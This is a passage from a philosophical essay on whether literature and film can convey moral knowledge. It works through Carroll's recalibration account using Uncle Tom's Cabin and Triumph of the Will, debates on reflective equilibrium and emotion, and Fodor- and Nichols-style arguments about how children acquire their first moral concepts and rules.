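A defender of acquisition might show that readers of Céline and Paley gain knowledge and still not satisfy Plumer (2020). In *Is There Such a Thing as Literary Cognition?*, he thinks the claim that people can learn from literary fiction is too easy to defend, because nobody doubts that historical novels contain history. He prefers a stricter claim, taken from the philosopher Mitchell Green, that what readers learn from a novel can depend "crucially on its being fictional". The work's being fiction has only to be an integral part of how the reader got the knowledge, even if she could have got it another way.

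Plumer thinks Nussbaum's view may fail this test. She says that readers of Dickens's *Hard Times* come to recognise factory workers as people with a rich inner life. Dickens had worked in a factory as a boy, and Plumer argues that readers learn the same thing however much of the book is autobiography. He also cites an argument that Primo Levi's memoir of a Nazi concentration camp may arouse more sympathy than a novel would, largely because it isn't fiction.

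*Journey to the End of the Night* seems to fail in the same way. Céline was wounded in the First World War, worked in Africa and practised as a doctor among the poor. If every page of the novel were true, readers could learn at least as well how the world looks to a disillusioned man, and Currie's objection would have less force because the man would be real. Paley's "Wants" has the same problem, because someone who overheard the same quarrel in a real library could be left with the same question.

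According to Plumer, fiction has its best chance when the author supposes something contrary to fact and works out the consequences. Robert Harris's *Fatherland* is set in 1964, after Germany has won the war in Europe, and thinking about what didn't happen can help people understand what did. Plumer concludes that fiction may alert readers to possibilities that are not actual but matter for understanding what is. Putnam's similar-sounding "knowledge of a possibility" concerns a possible way of seeing the actual world, and plenty of actual people have seen it that way. Plumer makes the same kind of complaint about David Lewis, who couldn't tell whether a dignified beggar was possible and thought a story could prove it, whereas Plumer thinks he has met dignified beggars in real life.

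Anyone who claims a special power for fiction should meet Plumer's demand, but it matters less for deciding what a particular reader acquired. If she learned from Céline how a cynic thinks, the existence of memoirs by cynics doesn't mean that she already knew it. Invention also has a practical advantage in Paley's case. Each of the narrator's wants raises a different difficulty for her ex-husband's idea of wanting. The narrator could have acted on one of them for eighteen years and didn't. Another, ending a war, was far beyond her, and a third concerns the past. Paley could invent all three wants and an ex-husband who brings up the subject, while a memoirist is unlikely to find that combination in her own life.

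### Testing the perspective

The best reply to the problem of warrant is to concede that a novel doesn't justify anyone in believing its view of life. James O. Young, in *Art and Knowledge* (2001), argues that works of art offer perspectives, which audiences can then test against their experience, much as Kivy and Novitz think readers test hypotheses. According to Plumer, Robert Stecker takes a similar view of fiction and adds that literature contains far too many possibilities for all of them to be true. On this view, a novelist's freedom to invent is no more a problem than a chemist getting a hypothesis from a dream. Stokke's defeater isn't an obstacle either, because a reader whose own experience supports an idea no longer relies on the novel to justify it.

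Bouveresse found a model for this kind of learning in a passage from Wittgenstein that Fasula quotes. Wittgenstein says that some people are better than others at judging whether expressions of feeling are genuine, and that their predictions are generally more accurate. He thinks people can learn to judge better, though only from experience and not by taking a course, and that another person can help by giving the right hint now and then. Paley might be a teacher of this sort, and her hint would be to listen to what people regret as well as what they ask for. If a reader takes the hint and her mother then surprises her less often, she has some evidence that it was a good one.

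Céline's hint is much harder to test. A reader who looks for selfish motives will find one behind every kindness, because any fact can be made to fit the outlook. If her neighbour refuses thanks and turns down the flat, she can say he enjoys thinking well of himself. Virvidakis, in *Formes et modes de la connaissance littéraire*, describes Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen's view that the truths people find in great novels are often platitudes, or generalities that nobody can verify or falsify. Cynicism in its broadest form does seem to be one of these generalities. A narrower claim, such as that people stop helping when no one is there to thank them, is easier to check, and a reader who checks it may find people like Alcide in her own life. But she would have to decide beforehand what would count against the claim, which few people do after finishing a novel.

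Gibson also objects that this kind of account describes readers instead of works. The reader turns the theme of *Othello* into a sentence, perhaps that jealousy can destroy what we hold most dear, and then tests it, but the sentence isn't in the play. As with the student of Plato, this objection affects how much credit the work should get, not what the reader knows.

Whether the testing reply leads back to clarification depends on what the reader uses for the test. If she tests Paley's hint on memories of her mother, she is using evidence she already had, and Carroll has described her correctly. But she might test it over the next ten years on people she hasn't met yet. In that case she couldn't have derived her conclusion when she finished the story, because much of the evidence for it didn't exist. Carroll's account would have to be broadened considerably to cover her. An acquisition account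 fits her better, as long as it claims only that Paley supplied the hypothesis, not the support for it.

Moral conclusions need more than observation. Experience may show the reader that her mother had wanted to travel for forty years and never mentioned it, but it can't show on its own that the family wronged her mother by taking her silence for contentment. To conclude that, the reader must also believe that people should take some trouble to find out what those close to them want, and she probably believed this before she read Paley. A man who thinks his wife's wants don't matter could read the same story, use its hint to learn correctly what she wants, and still see nothing to apologise for.

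## Uncle Tom's Cabin and Triumph of the Will: when existing beliefs are wrong

Clarification works with what a person already believes, so what can it do for someone whose beliefs are bad? The white theatregoer imagined at *A Raisin in the Sun* was fair-minded but inattentive. But many readers of Harriet Beecher Stowe's antislavery novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* in 1852 thought slavery was permissible, and some owned slaves.

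Carroll came to this problem by way of the emotions. Popular storytellers need audiences to love or hate a character almost at once, and they manage it by relying on moral convictions that the audience brought along. Carroll (2021), in *Moral Change*, asks how, in that case, a story could ever lead people to pity someone who used to disgust them. (The essay first appeared in a collection that Choi and Frey (2014) edited.)

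### Moving a feeling to a new object

Carroll borrows the idea of a calibration file from the philosopher Jesse Prinz. A calibration file is a mental record of the kinds of thing that have set off a given emotion. The file for fear might include the look of a rattlesnake. Files also contain what Ronald de Sousa calls paradigm scenarios, patterns of events that typically go with an emotion. When something matches an entry, people usually feel the emotion before they have classified the thing. Carroll thinks this explains most of the emotions that popular films produce, though not every emotion people have.

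An author can move a person or a group from one file to another, but she can't create a file from nothing. Suppose you dislike a colleague because she seems snobbish, and your friends tell you she is shy. If you then remember how you behaved when you were intimidated, you start to see her silence differently and sympathise with her. De Sousa compares this to cantilevering, in which a builder supports a new balcony from an existing wall.

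This process does not guarantee that the colleague is shy. If your friends were wrong, the same steps have led you to replace a true belief with a false one. Recalibration explains how your feelings changed, but you have learned something only if she really is shy.

Stowe attacks slavery by showing how it separates families. A Kentucky planter in debt agrees to sell two of his slaves to a trader named Haley: Tom, who has a wife and children, and Harry, the small son of a woman named Eliza. Eliza escapes with Harry across the ice of the Ohio River. Tom goes south, and nearly everyone he meets on the way has lost a child, a parent or a spouse to a sale. Eliza's husband, George, saw his mother and her seven children sold one by one to different masters. A woman called Lucy drowns herself after Haley secretly sells her baby. Carroll suspects that Stowe writes more about these separations than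 about beatings, though he hasn't counted. Stowe also makes Tom a model Christian whose flogging recalls Christ's. Carroll thinks this strongly affected American readers of the time, but that the separated families better explain why the book has moved people all over the world.

### What three of Stowe's characters would need to learn

Stowe put several defenders of slavery in the novel, and they are wrong in different ways. Senator Bird of Ohio has just voted to punish people who help fugitives. He is also an affectionate father who has recently buried a son. Stowe writes that his idea of a fugitive was "only an idea of the letters that spell the word". Then Eliza arrives at his house, half frozen, and asks his wife whether she has ever lost a child. That night he drives Eliza and her son Harry to safety. A reader like Bird fits Carroll's view very well. Bird already believed that nobody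 should take a child from a loving mother, but he had never thought of his law as a way of doing it.

Marie St. Clare, a slaveholder in New Orleans, has separated her servant Mammy from Mammy's husband and children. She finds it absurd to compare Mammy's love for her children with her own love for her daughter, Eva. So Marie accepts the principle about mothers but denies that it covers Mammy. To correct a reader like Marie, Stowe has to change that reader's mind about what enslaved women feel, and an invented Eliza is no evidence of that. But such a reader sees her own servants every day, and the novel might lead her to notice a grief she had been explaining away. Readers who lived far from slavery needed other sources, and Stowe published one in 1853, a collection of documents supporting the story.

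On the riverboat where Haley keeps his slaves below deck, a clergyman tells the other passengers that Providence intended Africans to be servants, and he quotes Scripture to prove it. He can believe this without denying that they suffer. A young man answers him with the golden rule, which is also Scripture. The clergyman presumably accepts both texts, so he can derive both that the sale of Lucy's baby was wrong and that it was permissible. Derivability was supposed to show that a person's own beliefs support a conclusion, but when those beliefs conflict, he can derive whichever conclusion he prefers. He could restore consistency by deciding, as many real clergymen did, that the golden rule requires masters to be kind but not to free anyone.

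Carroll says that an author who faces a bias such as racism will try to outweigh it with a more entrenched one, such as attachment to the family. This may be how the clergyman would change his mind, but an entrenched conviction needn't be true. Attachment to the family might also lead a slaveholder to refuse to free anyone, because he wants his children to inherit his property.

Readers who turned against slavery had extended an old principle to people they used to leave out. They had also come to know a moral truth they used to deny. Both descriptions fit Senator Bird, and it matters little which we choose for him. The second is more informative about the clergyman, because he had an argument for the opposite view and has had to give up part of it. Calling his change an extension suggests that he had merely overlooked enslaved people.

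As evidence that people did change, Carroll cites the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, who reported that rough young men cheered antislavery speeches at a stage version of the novel. Garrison was delighted because such men had a reputation for violence against Black people. But they could cheer a fugitive on a stage without risking anything, and ten years later white mobs in New York killed Black residents during the draft riots. Carroll thinks the novel was only one of many forces in a change that had already begun, and that a single story rarely converts people.

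### Somebody's son

Carroll's other example shows a drawback of relying on the family. In Jonathan Demme's film *Philadelphia*, a law firm fires Andrew Beckett, a gay man, because he has AIDS. The lawyer who takes his case, Joe Miller, has told his wife how much homosexuality disgusts him. Demme links Miller's decisions about Beckett to images of Miller's wife and baby. He also keeps Beckett's parents and siblings in view at the trial, though the plot doesn't need them there. According to Carroll, the film appeals to Beckett's right to justice through his place in a loving family rather than through abstract human rights.

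A viewer who sympathises with Beckett as somebody's son may reach the correct verdict but have no idea what to say about a man whose parents threw him out for being gay, even though that man has the same right not to lose his job. Her belief about Beckett is true, but her reason for it leaves out many of the people it should cover. Whether she has moral understanding in Carroll's sense would depend on whether she could apply what she learned to someone without a family in the courtroom.

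### Comradeship at Nuremberg

Carroll admits that angels and demons can both use recalibration. His demonic example is *Triumph of the Will*, Leni Riefenstahl's film of the Nazi Party's 1934 rally at Nuremberg, which he says invokes community. The film is a documentary, but Riefenstahl worked on her audience much as Stowe did. Young men in a tent camp wash, shave and laugh over breakfast. A mother carries her child up to Hitler's car. Members of the labour service call out which part of Germany they come from, and later lower their flags for the dead of the First World War.

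A German viewer in 1935 probably already believed that comradeship is good, that people should sometimes put their country before themselves and that the dead of a lost war deserve honour. None of these beliefs is monstrous. He might then have reasoned that a movement which unites a divided people deserves support, that the Nazi movement was plainly doing so, and that he should therefore support it. He would have derived his conclusion from his own beliefs and what he saw on the screen. Carroll can refuse to call this clarification, since the conclusion is false and so isn't knowledge, but that wouldn't have helped the viewer notice his mistake.

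Clark (2002), in *Fiction as a Kind of Philosophy*, argues that narrative is considerably more powerful than argument at changing beliefs, and that people can reach moral truth through such changes. He may be right on both counts, but Riefenstahl's *Triumph of the Will* had the same power, so a story's power to change beliefs doesn't show that the new beliefs are true.

Carroll suggests that people have a safeguard because, even after a story has set off an emotion, they can ask whether the scenario fits with the rest of what they think and feel. In the *Republic*, Socrates proposes to tell the citizens that they are all one family, born from the same earth, and Carroll doubts that this will reconcile many readers to the rule of philosopher kings. Similarly, a viewer of Riefenstahl's film might remember a Jewish colleague who lost his post in 1933 and ask why the comradeship on screen doesn't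 include him.

Checking a story against what one already believes helps protect people whose beliefs are mostly sound, but it also makes bad moral beliefs harder to correct. A viewer who already hated Jews would have found that *Triumph of the Will* fitted his beliefs perfectly. The same check would have led many Southern readers to reject *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, because Stowe's picture of enslaved people conflicted with nearly everything they believed about them.

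### DePaul and Baccarini on overturning an outlook

The philosopher Michael DePaul thinks that a person may rightly let an experience overturn a coherent moral outlook. He discussed literature's role in moral inquiry in *Argument and Perception* (1988) and developed his proposal in a 1993 book. According to Baccarini, the proposal starts from wide reflective equilibrium, which takes account of background theories as well as moral beliefs. DePaul holds that no other method is rational. Once a person has considered everything and found the coherent set of beliefs she accepts most firmly, she would be acting against her own best judgment if she adopted a different set or stayed neutral between the two.

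A person's moral beliefs could be perfectly coherent and still naive. DePaul therefore adds formative experience to coherence and calls the result "balance and refinement". A horse trainer who has watched horses run for years sees details of their movement that other people miss, and DePaul thinks moral sensibility can improve in a similar way. Art matters as a source of formative experience because nobody can live through everything that would educate them.

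DePaul knows that experience can also corrupt. Someone who condemns Nazism might test her opinion by going to Nazi meetings and watching *Triumph of the Will*, and end up admiring some of it. He answers that each person has to judge by her own standards whether she needs more experience and whether a particular experience is likely to corrupt her. Baccarini objects that, by those standards, refusing will always seem rational, because any experience that might change her whole outlook will look to her like a threat of corruption. A convinced Nazi could use the same reasoning to avoid anything that might make him a liberal. Baccarini also points out that the horse trainer improves gradually, while the moral changes that interest DePaul are radical.

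Baccarini would rather keep formative experience inside reflective equilibrium, where a person checks it against everything else she knows. He considers Cowley's example of a doctor with humanitarian ideals who goes to work among ethnic minorities, is disappointed in them and begins to see them as a racist would. The doctor can check whether his patients really differ from his own community in the ways he imagines, what social causes might explain any differences, and whether he is simply hurt that nobody thanked him. Baccarini thinks viewers should test films the same way, by comparing *Triumph of the Will* and Charlie Chaplin's satire *The Great Dictator* with what they know about Nazism, its consequences, and other regimes that claimed that one race had a right to dominate the rest.

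This is better advice than DePaul's, because whether the doctor is right about his patients doesn't depend on his outlook. But most of the consequences of Nazism still lay ahead in 1935, and a committed Nazi could know about the dismissals and approve of them. If his beliefs were consistent and his facts accurate, Baccarini's method might not change his views.

The rules for what goes into the equilibrium help a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that most philosophers admit only considered judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain from the answer. This excludes a slaveholder's opinion that slavery is just. It also excludes what a reader concludes while crying over Eliza, or a viewer concludes just after Riefenstahl's film, so both would have to reconsider once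 they had calmed down. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* defends a more radical version, which also gives weight to other people's beliefs and to "a balanced range of potentially formative activities", which a person who had seen only *Triumph of the Will* would lack.

### When a feeling contradicts a belief

A Nazi with a coherent outlook could still have a feeling that his outlook doesn't explain. In *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, Hutton (2023) gives the example of Tolstoy, who watched an execution in Paris as a young man. Tolstoy had believed that capital punishment could be justified if it served human progress. When he saw the head come off and heard it drop into the box, he knew that no theory of progress could justify it. Hutton argues that no new fact explains this change, since Tolstoy already knew what a guillotine does. His horror presented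 the killing to him as wrong, and he gave up the theory.

Hutton treats an emotion as defeasible evidence, meaning it supports a moral belief unless the person has reason to distrust the emotion. People's emotions can be rather unreliable and still lead to knowledge, as long as most of the misplaced ones come with warning signs that people heed. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn sincerely believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but feels guilty at the thought of doing it. Hutton would count the guilt as evidence against the belief.

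Some philosophers would say that Tolstoy must have been applying a moral belief he already had. Hutton thinks this is ad hoc, although it isn't far-fetched here, because Tolstoy grew up in the Orthodox Church and had certainly heard that killing is wrong. Still, he had known the commandment for years while he believed in progress, and something had to change the weight he gave it. If his horror changed it, and for a good reason, then he gained something that his earlier beliefs didn't contain. A clarificationist can reply that he must always have been capable of horror, but he could have had that capacity without knowing that executions are wrong.

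But disgust is an emotion too. Many of Stowe's white contemporaries felt disgust towards Black people, and on Hutton's account this gave them some justification for thinking badly of Black people until they noticed a reason to doubt it. Hutton says that emotional responses depend on upbringing, and his claims are about people who pay proper attention to reasons for doubt. But someone raised among people who shared the disgust might never come across such a reason.

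### Scrutiny before refinement

Taylor therefore wants people to examine their habits of perception before they refine them. He accepts much of Nussbaum's account of moral attention, including her comparison of a moral agent to an artist who improvises within a tradition she has absorbed. But that tradition also includes the ready-made racial images that worried him about Carroll's view, and people may improvise on those. Taylor mentions Henry James's *What Maisie Knew*, whose young heroine sees a "brown" lady as a dreadful human monkey. Maisie is one of James's most observant characters, and apparently nothing in the novel corrects her.

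Taylor also describes a kind of film he calls a drama of moral gentrification. In *Mississippi Burning*, for example, racial injustice mainly challenges the self-respect of essentially blameless white people, while Black characters recede into the background. Parts of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* are open to the same complaint. Carroll suspects that Stowe included the death of Marie's daughter, Eva, so that white readers would transfer Eva's father's grief to Black parents. Some readers surely did, but others could easily have cried over Eva and forgotten Mammy's children. Stowe also writes of Africans as naturally docile and childlike, and she sends Eliza's family to Liberia at the end. A reader could finish the novel with a true belief about slavery and a stronger stereotype of enslaved people.

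Harold's example of *The Confessions of Nat Turner* is more troubling because sympathy itself may do the harm. Styron, who was white, wrote the novel in the rebel leader's voice, and in 1968 ten Black writers published a volume of replies. They objected, among other things, that he had made Turner long for a white girl and left out his wife. Harold worries that white readers would believe they now knew what it was like to be enslaved and would rely on that belief in ethical or political decisions. Like Currie, he thinks readers tend to believe what they read in fiction unless something prompts them to examine it more closely. A reader who felt very close to Styron's Turner would have little reason to do so. Harold adds, citing the psychologist Richard Gerrig, that even a claim readers reject may be easier to believe the next time they meet it.

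An audience can also get more from a work than is in it. Steven Spielberg's 1985 film of Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple* follows Celie, a Black woman who eventually leaves a violent husband. Many Black critics thought the film reinforced prejudices about Black men. Harold discusses Jacqueline Bobo's interviews with fifteen Black women, who mostly admired the film. They seemed to disregard the slapstick that Bobo thought undermined the serious scenes, and they paid attention to how Celie grew. Harold thinks their version was morally richer than Spielberg's and that viewers can learn from one another in such discussions. All fifteen had also read the novel, so some of their understanding may have come from Walker. Still, scenes that could confirm one viewer's prejudices were useful to viewers who knew enough to resist them.

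### Asking the people concerned

Stowe and Riefenstahl both attached an old feeling to a new object, so whether their audiences learned something or were corrupted depends on whether the object deserved the feeling. Enslaved mothers did love their children. The Nazi Party was not the community of all Germans it appeared to be at Nuremberg, since it was driving some Germans out of their jobs and had murdered others that summer. Baccarini's version of clarificationism is better for telling the two cases apart, because a reader who treats her new conviction as a conclusion can look for a false premise. If she says only that a story gave her a new way of seeing, as an admirer of Riefenstahl also could, she has nothing specific to check.

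But a reader can't always check the premise against what she already knows, and in those cases the acquisition account is closer to the truth. A reader in 1852 who wondered whether to believe Stowe could have turned to the autobiography that Frederick Douglass published in 1845, after escaping from slavery. Douglass's master had separated him from his mother when he was an infant. She sometimes walked twelve miles at night, after a day's work in the fields, to lie down beside him. When he heard that she had died, he felt about as much as he would have at the death of a stranger.

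Douglass confirms Stowe's account of separation but also corrects the lesson her readers were likely to draw. Slavery broke up loving families, and it also stopped some children from ever knowing their mothers well enough to love them. Nobody could have derived this from Eliza's story and a belief in the value of family. A German who asked his dismissed colleague about the new community in 1935 would have learned something comparable, if he was willing to take the man's word.

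## What a learner needs before a story can teach it anything

The slaveholders who read Stowe and the Germans who watched Riefenstahl already had moral beliefs, some of them bad. But babies don't seem to have any, so each of these people must at some point have learned something about right and wrong for the first time. It is surprisingly hard to explain how a story could have taught them that.

In Beatrix Potter's *The Tale of Peter Rabbit*, Peter's mother tells her children to stay out of Mr McGregor's garden, where their father had an accident and was put in a pie. Peter goes in, eats too much, loses his clothes while Mr McGregor chases him, and spends the evening in bed with camomile tea. His sisters, who obeyed, have blackberries. A listener who could follow these events but had no morality at all might learn that gardens are dangerous. It is less clear how she could learn that Peter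 did anything wrong, or that his disobedience matters more to the story than a detail like the pie.

### Two arguments about the first lesson

One argument is directed at the idea that stories only ever clarify.

1. A story can clarify only moral knowledge that a person already has.
2. Everyone begins life with no moral knowledge.
3. So nobody got her first moral knowledge by having a story clarify it.
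4. So if stories only clarify, everyone got her first moral knowledge from something other than a story.

Carroll can accept the conclusion, since children also have parents and siblings to learn from. Rottman and Kelemen (2012) mention evidence that children who learn that an unfamiliar action makes other children cry will judge it to be wrong. But if a child who knew nothing about an action can learn from other children's crying, Carroll has to explain why the child can't learn the same thing from a story. He could reply, correctly, that a character's crying isn't evidence of what makes real people cry, but the child can check the next day whether the action has that effect.

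The premise that everyone starts with no moral knowledge is also disputable. *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* argues that children's intuitive grasp of something like law goes well beyond anything people have taught them, which gives some reason to think that part of it is innate. If so, people have some moral knowledge before anyone teaches them, and stories could be clarifying it from the beginning.

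The other argument makes trouble for acquisition.

1. A listener can learn from a story that an act is wrong only if she recognises that someone is condemning it.
2. She can't recognise condemnation unless she has the concept of wrongness.
3. At her first moral lesson, she doesn't have this concept.
4. So her first moral lesson can't come from a story.

The first premise has exceptions. A child could hear in a story that hitting made a rabbit cry and be left to react, though she would have to care about the rabbit. But Rottman and Kelemen point out that some transgressions have no tangible consequences, so reasoning about their effects can't show a child that they are wrong. For those, she seems to need someone's disapproval.

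The second premise is weaker than it looks, because people can respond to disapproval without classifying it as moral. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes studies in which adults rated faces or pieces of music and then heard whether other people agreed. Disagreement activated areas of the brain that process punishment, although nobody had done anything wrong. So a small child might notice that her father reads "naughty" in the voice he uses when she pulls the cat's tail, and group Peter's trip to the garden with pulling the cat's tail. Her group may be no more than "things that get that voice", which gives her something to start from but isn't yet the concept of wrongness.

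The third premise assumes that a child acquires the concept no earlier than her first belief that uses it. If she could have the concept before she had any opinion about what falls under it, a story could still give her that first opinion. The argument also proves too much, because if "her mother" replaces "a story", it seems to show that mothers can't give first moral lessons either. Anyone who accepts the argument must explain how people get the concept at all.

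### Fodor and the concept of wrongness

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that people don't learn concepts. *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo* (Deigan, 2021) sets out Fodor's reasoning step by step. Applied to the concept of wrongness, it goes like this.

1. To learn the concept of wrongness by testing hypotheses, a child must consider a hypothesis about what it is for an act to be wrong.
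2. To consider that hypothesis, she must be able to think of an act as wrong.
3. Anyone who can think of an act as wrong already has the concept.
4. So she can't learn the concept by testing hypotheses.

Fodor adds that testing hypotheses is the only way anyone could learn a concept, and concludes that nobody learns one.

In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) distinguish three versions of Fodor's argument. In 1975 it was mainly about basic concepts, which a person can't build from others she has. Suppose a psychologist uses the made-up word "dax" for things that are small or red. Someone who has the concepts of smallness and redness can combine them and test whether the combination fits. She can't do this with a basic concept, because any hypothesis that expresses it already contains it. Fodor later extended the argument to every concept. At a 2005 symposium,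 transcribed in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker 2005), he said that anyone who can think about being an unmarried man already has the concept of a bachelor, so she can't learn that one either.

The earlier version seems more serious for morality. We would naturally say that a child who assembled "small or red" for the first time had learned something. Philosophers have long disputed whether she could assemble "wrong" in the same way. She could easily build "things that make people angry", but that isn't what "wrong" means, since people get angry about decent acts. "Things that people *should* be angry about" is closer, but "should" is a concept of the same kind. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that nobody could define goodness in other terms, and if wrongness is like that, even Fodor's 1975 argument applies to it.

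Several people have tried to avoid this conclusion. At the symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler replied that a newborn has no concepts in which to state a hypothesis, so it must start learning some other way. She thinks babies notice patterns in how things move and redescribe them in simpler terms. They come to class something as an animal if it starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. Her account requires only about sixteen innate notions, such as up, contact and container. This is a good reply to the claim that learning must be hypothesis testing, but none of the sixteen notions is moral, and a concept like "wrong" is far removed from one like "container".

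Deigan grants that learners test hypotheses but denies that they must already be able to think a hypothesis in order to consider it. A terrible golfer can hit a hole-in-one by luck without being able to hit holes-in-one. Similarly, a mind that generates hypotheses partly at random might hit on a thought about wrongness that it couldn't have produced at will. If experience then confirms the thought, the learner may become able to think it at will. A story could supply some of that experience. This account seems to work best for thoughts that a mind can assemble from parts, so it leaves Moore's problem unsolved.

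Even if all the replies fail, the argument supports Carroll less than it seems to. Fodor thought people might acquire a concept without learning it, much as a duckling imprints on its mother, so a concept nobody learns need not be innate. In 2008 he suggested that people first learn a stereotype and that the brain then produces the concept through a non-psychological process. Stories are full of moral stereotypes, so a child could acquire the concept of cruelty partly because of Cinderella's stepmother, though on Fodor's view the story wouldn't have taught the child that concept.

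He also had no objection to people acquiring beliefs. A child might be born with the concept of wrongness, as Meno's slave was supposedly born with his geometry, and still have no idea that stealing was wrong until she heard Mr McGregor shout at Peter Rabbit. She would then have acquired her first moral belief from a story.

### Wittgenstein: no first belief

Both arguments assume that a person has one piece of moral knowledge before any other. Wittgenstein (1969) gives a reason to doubt this in *On Certainty*. He remarks in section 141 that when people first begin to believe anything, they believe a whole system of propositions rather than a single proposition, and that the whole becomes clear to them gradually.

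To believe that Peter was naughty in *Peter Rabbit*, a child must also believe that he heard his mother, that he could have stayed out of the garden, and that mothers are entitled to forbid things. If she thinks he stole, she must believe that lettuces can belong to somebody. It is hard to imagine her having any one of these beliefs with none of the others. She probably heard the story many times while they were forming, and there may have been no single moment when she went from having no moral beliefs to having some.

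If that is right, there may be no definite answer, for some hearings, to whether the listener already had the moral knowledge or the story supplied it. A story could help to form the same beliefs that it relies on, with each hearing making the next one easier to follow. The question can still have a clear answer for other hearings, just as most males are clearly boys or clearly men even though there is no exact moment at which a boy becomes a man.

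Wittgenstein was discussing claims like "the earth existed long before my birth", so applying his remark to morality extends it. His next remarks suggest how that extension might go. TheCollector's *Wittgenstein on Certainty* quotes one in which a child learns to believe a host of things, meaning that it learns to act according to them, and "Bit by bit there forms a system". Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard's *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty* includes a defence of the reading on which the most basic certainties aren't propositions at all. On this reading, a child might begin with ways of behaving, such as giving a toy back, and only later be able to state anything. In that case, her first moral lesson wouldn't be a proposition that a story had to convey.

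In a separate paper, Moyal-Sharrock quotes an observer who was struck by how many of the words a young child hears are accompanied by actions. Adults make animal noises while telling stories about the country, and say "up we go" as they lift the child. So the child may pick up the disapproval in *Peter Rabbit* from her father's face as he reads.

Wittgenstein's "gradually" isn't an explanation, because it replaces one puzzling step with many small ones and leaves them all unexplained. It also doesn't distinguish a good system from a bad one, since slaveholders' children absorbed theirs gradually too.

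### Nichols and the size of a rule

The most detailed account of the small steps is statistical. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) try to explain how people come to draw fine moral distinctions. Many rules, for example, forbid causing a bad outcome but not letting it happen, and parents rarely point this out. Nativists take this as evidence of an innate moral grammar, but Nichols and colleagues think ordinary statistical inference could produce the distinction.

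Learners rely on the size principle. When one hypothesis covers only part of what another covers, and all the examples fall inside that part, the smaller hypothesis is the better bet. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains this with dice. If a friend rolls a die twelve times and never gets more than five, the die could have ten sides, but those rolls would be quite a coincidence. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, found support for the principle in varied data on how people generalise, though none of the data concerned morality.

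Suppose a child is trying to work out which of two rules applies to other people's belongings. The narrow rule forbids four ways of damaging something: breaking it, tearing it, scribbling on it and throwing it away. The wide rule forbids those four and eight ways of letting something come to harm, such as not fetching a sister's book in from the rain, making twelve in all. At first, the child thinks the two rules are equally likely.

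She then hears of three violations, drawn at random from whatever the correct rule forbids, with repeats allowed. Someone tears a map, someone breaks a cup and someone tears a letter. If the narrow rule is correct, each of these had a 1 in 4 chance of coming up, so the chance of all three is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. If the wide rule is correct, each had a 1 in 12 chance, and the chance of all three is (1/12)³, or 1 in 1,728. Bayes' theorem says to multiply the odds she started with by the ratio between these chances:

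1 × (1/64) ÷ (1/1,728) = 27

The odds are now 27 to 1 for the narrow rule, a probability of 27/28, or about 0.96. Nobody has told her that letting things come to harm is allowed. She has inferred that it probably is, because nobody complained about it.

The answer changes a good deal with what she brings and how she gets her examples.

| What the child brings or hears | Odds for the narrow rule | Probability |
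|---|---|---|
| Equal starting odds, three violations | 27 to 1 | 0.96 |
| Equal starting odds, one violation | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Starting odds of 9 to 1 for the wide rule, three violations | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| The same three violations, then someone leaves a book in the rain and gets a scolding | 0 | 0 |
| Starting probability of zero for the narrow rule, any number of violations | 0 | 0 |
| Equal starting odds, but she can't tell which acts are violations | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |

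Adults in the experiments behaved much as this predicts. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants who saw examples of people causing an outcome extended the rule to other ways of causing outcomes, but not to failures to prevent them. To teach participants that the rule covered omissions, the researchers had to include omissions among the examples. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants settled on the narrow kind of rule after a single violation. They suggest that people have already learned many rules about acts and so expect the next one to be similar. That explanation wouldn't apply to someone learning her first rule.

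People also do not always start out treating narrow and inclusive rules as equally likely. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) asked 480 adults and 120 children whether a new rule applied to one invented group of people or to everybody. The adults and the seven- and eight-year-olds considered which group the violators came from. The five- and six-year-olds mostly thought that the rule applied to everybody, whatever they had seen. Overall, participants favoured inclusive rules more than a learner who started with equal odds would have.

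The last two rows of the table matter most for a first lesson. If a learner has ruled out the correct answer by giving it a probability of zero, no evidence can help her, because zero multiplied by 27, or by 27 million, is still zero. Much the same is true of a rule she can't formulate. As Rule and Piantadosi explain, this kind of inference changes the scores of the hypotheses a learner already has and never adds a new one. Nichols's account therefore doesn't answer Fodor. It explains what a child does once she has the idea of a rule and of someone breaking it.

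If a learner can't tell condemned acts from others, *Peter Rabbit* is only a series of events to her. Peter eats radishes, his mother buys buns, and Mr McGregor plants cabbages. She would hear about all of these whichever moral rule was correct, so they give her no evidence for one rule over another. To get any evidence, she must be able to pick out the violations, at least by someone's tone of voice.

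The calculation also assumes that the child sees a random selection of examples. This is a problem for stories, though mostly not for parents, because authors choose their examples. A picture-book author might think a torn map looks better on the page than a book nobody brought inside, and so draw only acts of damage whichever rule she believed in. The three violations would then be equally likely under either rule, so the odds would stay at 1 to 1, and a child who treated them as a random sample would be far too confident.

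### Is a rule learned this way moral knowledge?

May's main reservation is that the evidence in Nichols's account consists mostly of what parents or society treat as violations, which isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. A girl in Marie St. Clare's household might have seen theft condemned, in life or in stories, only when the victim was white. By the size principle, she should conclude that the rule against stealing probably protects only white people. Her inference would be rational, and she would know something true about the rule her family follows, but she wouldn't have moral knowledge about stealing.

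A single case with an enslaved victim would refute the narrow rule if the learner accepted it as a violation. She may not accept it if she reads about it in a novel her parents despise.

*Learning social rules* objects that learning a rule is different from understanding what it is for. Someone who asks why people have a right to own property will struggle to find a purpose that covers men but not women, and can then improve the rule she was taught. This is close to what Carroll means by moral understanding, and it may be how the girl eventually corrects her mistake. It requires her to see what theft does to its victims and care about it, not just to have a list of violations.

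### Four ways to have no moral understanding

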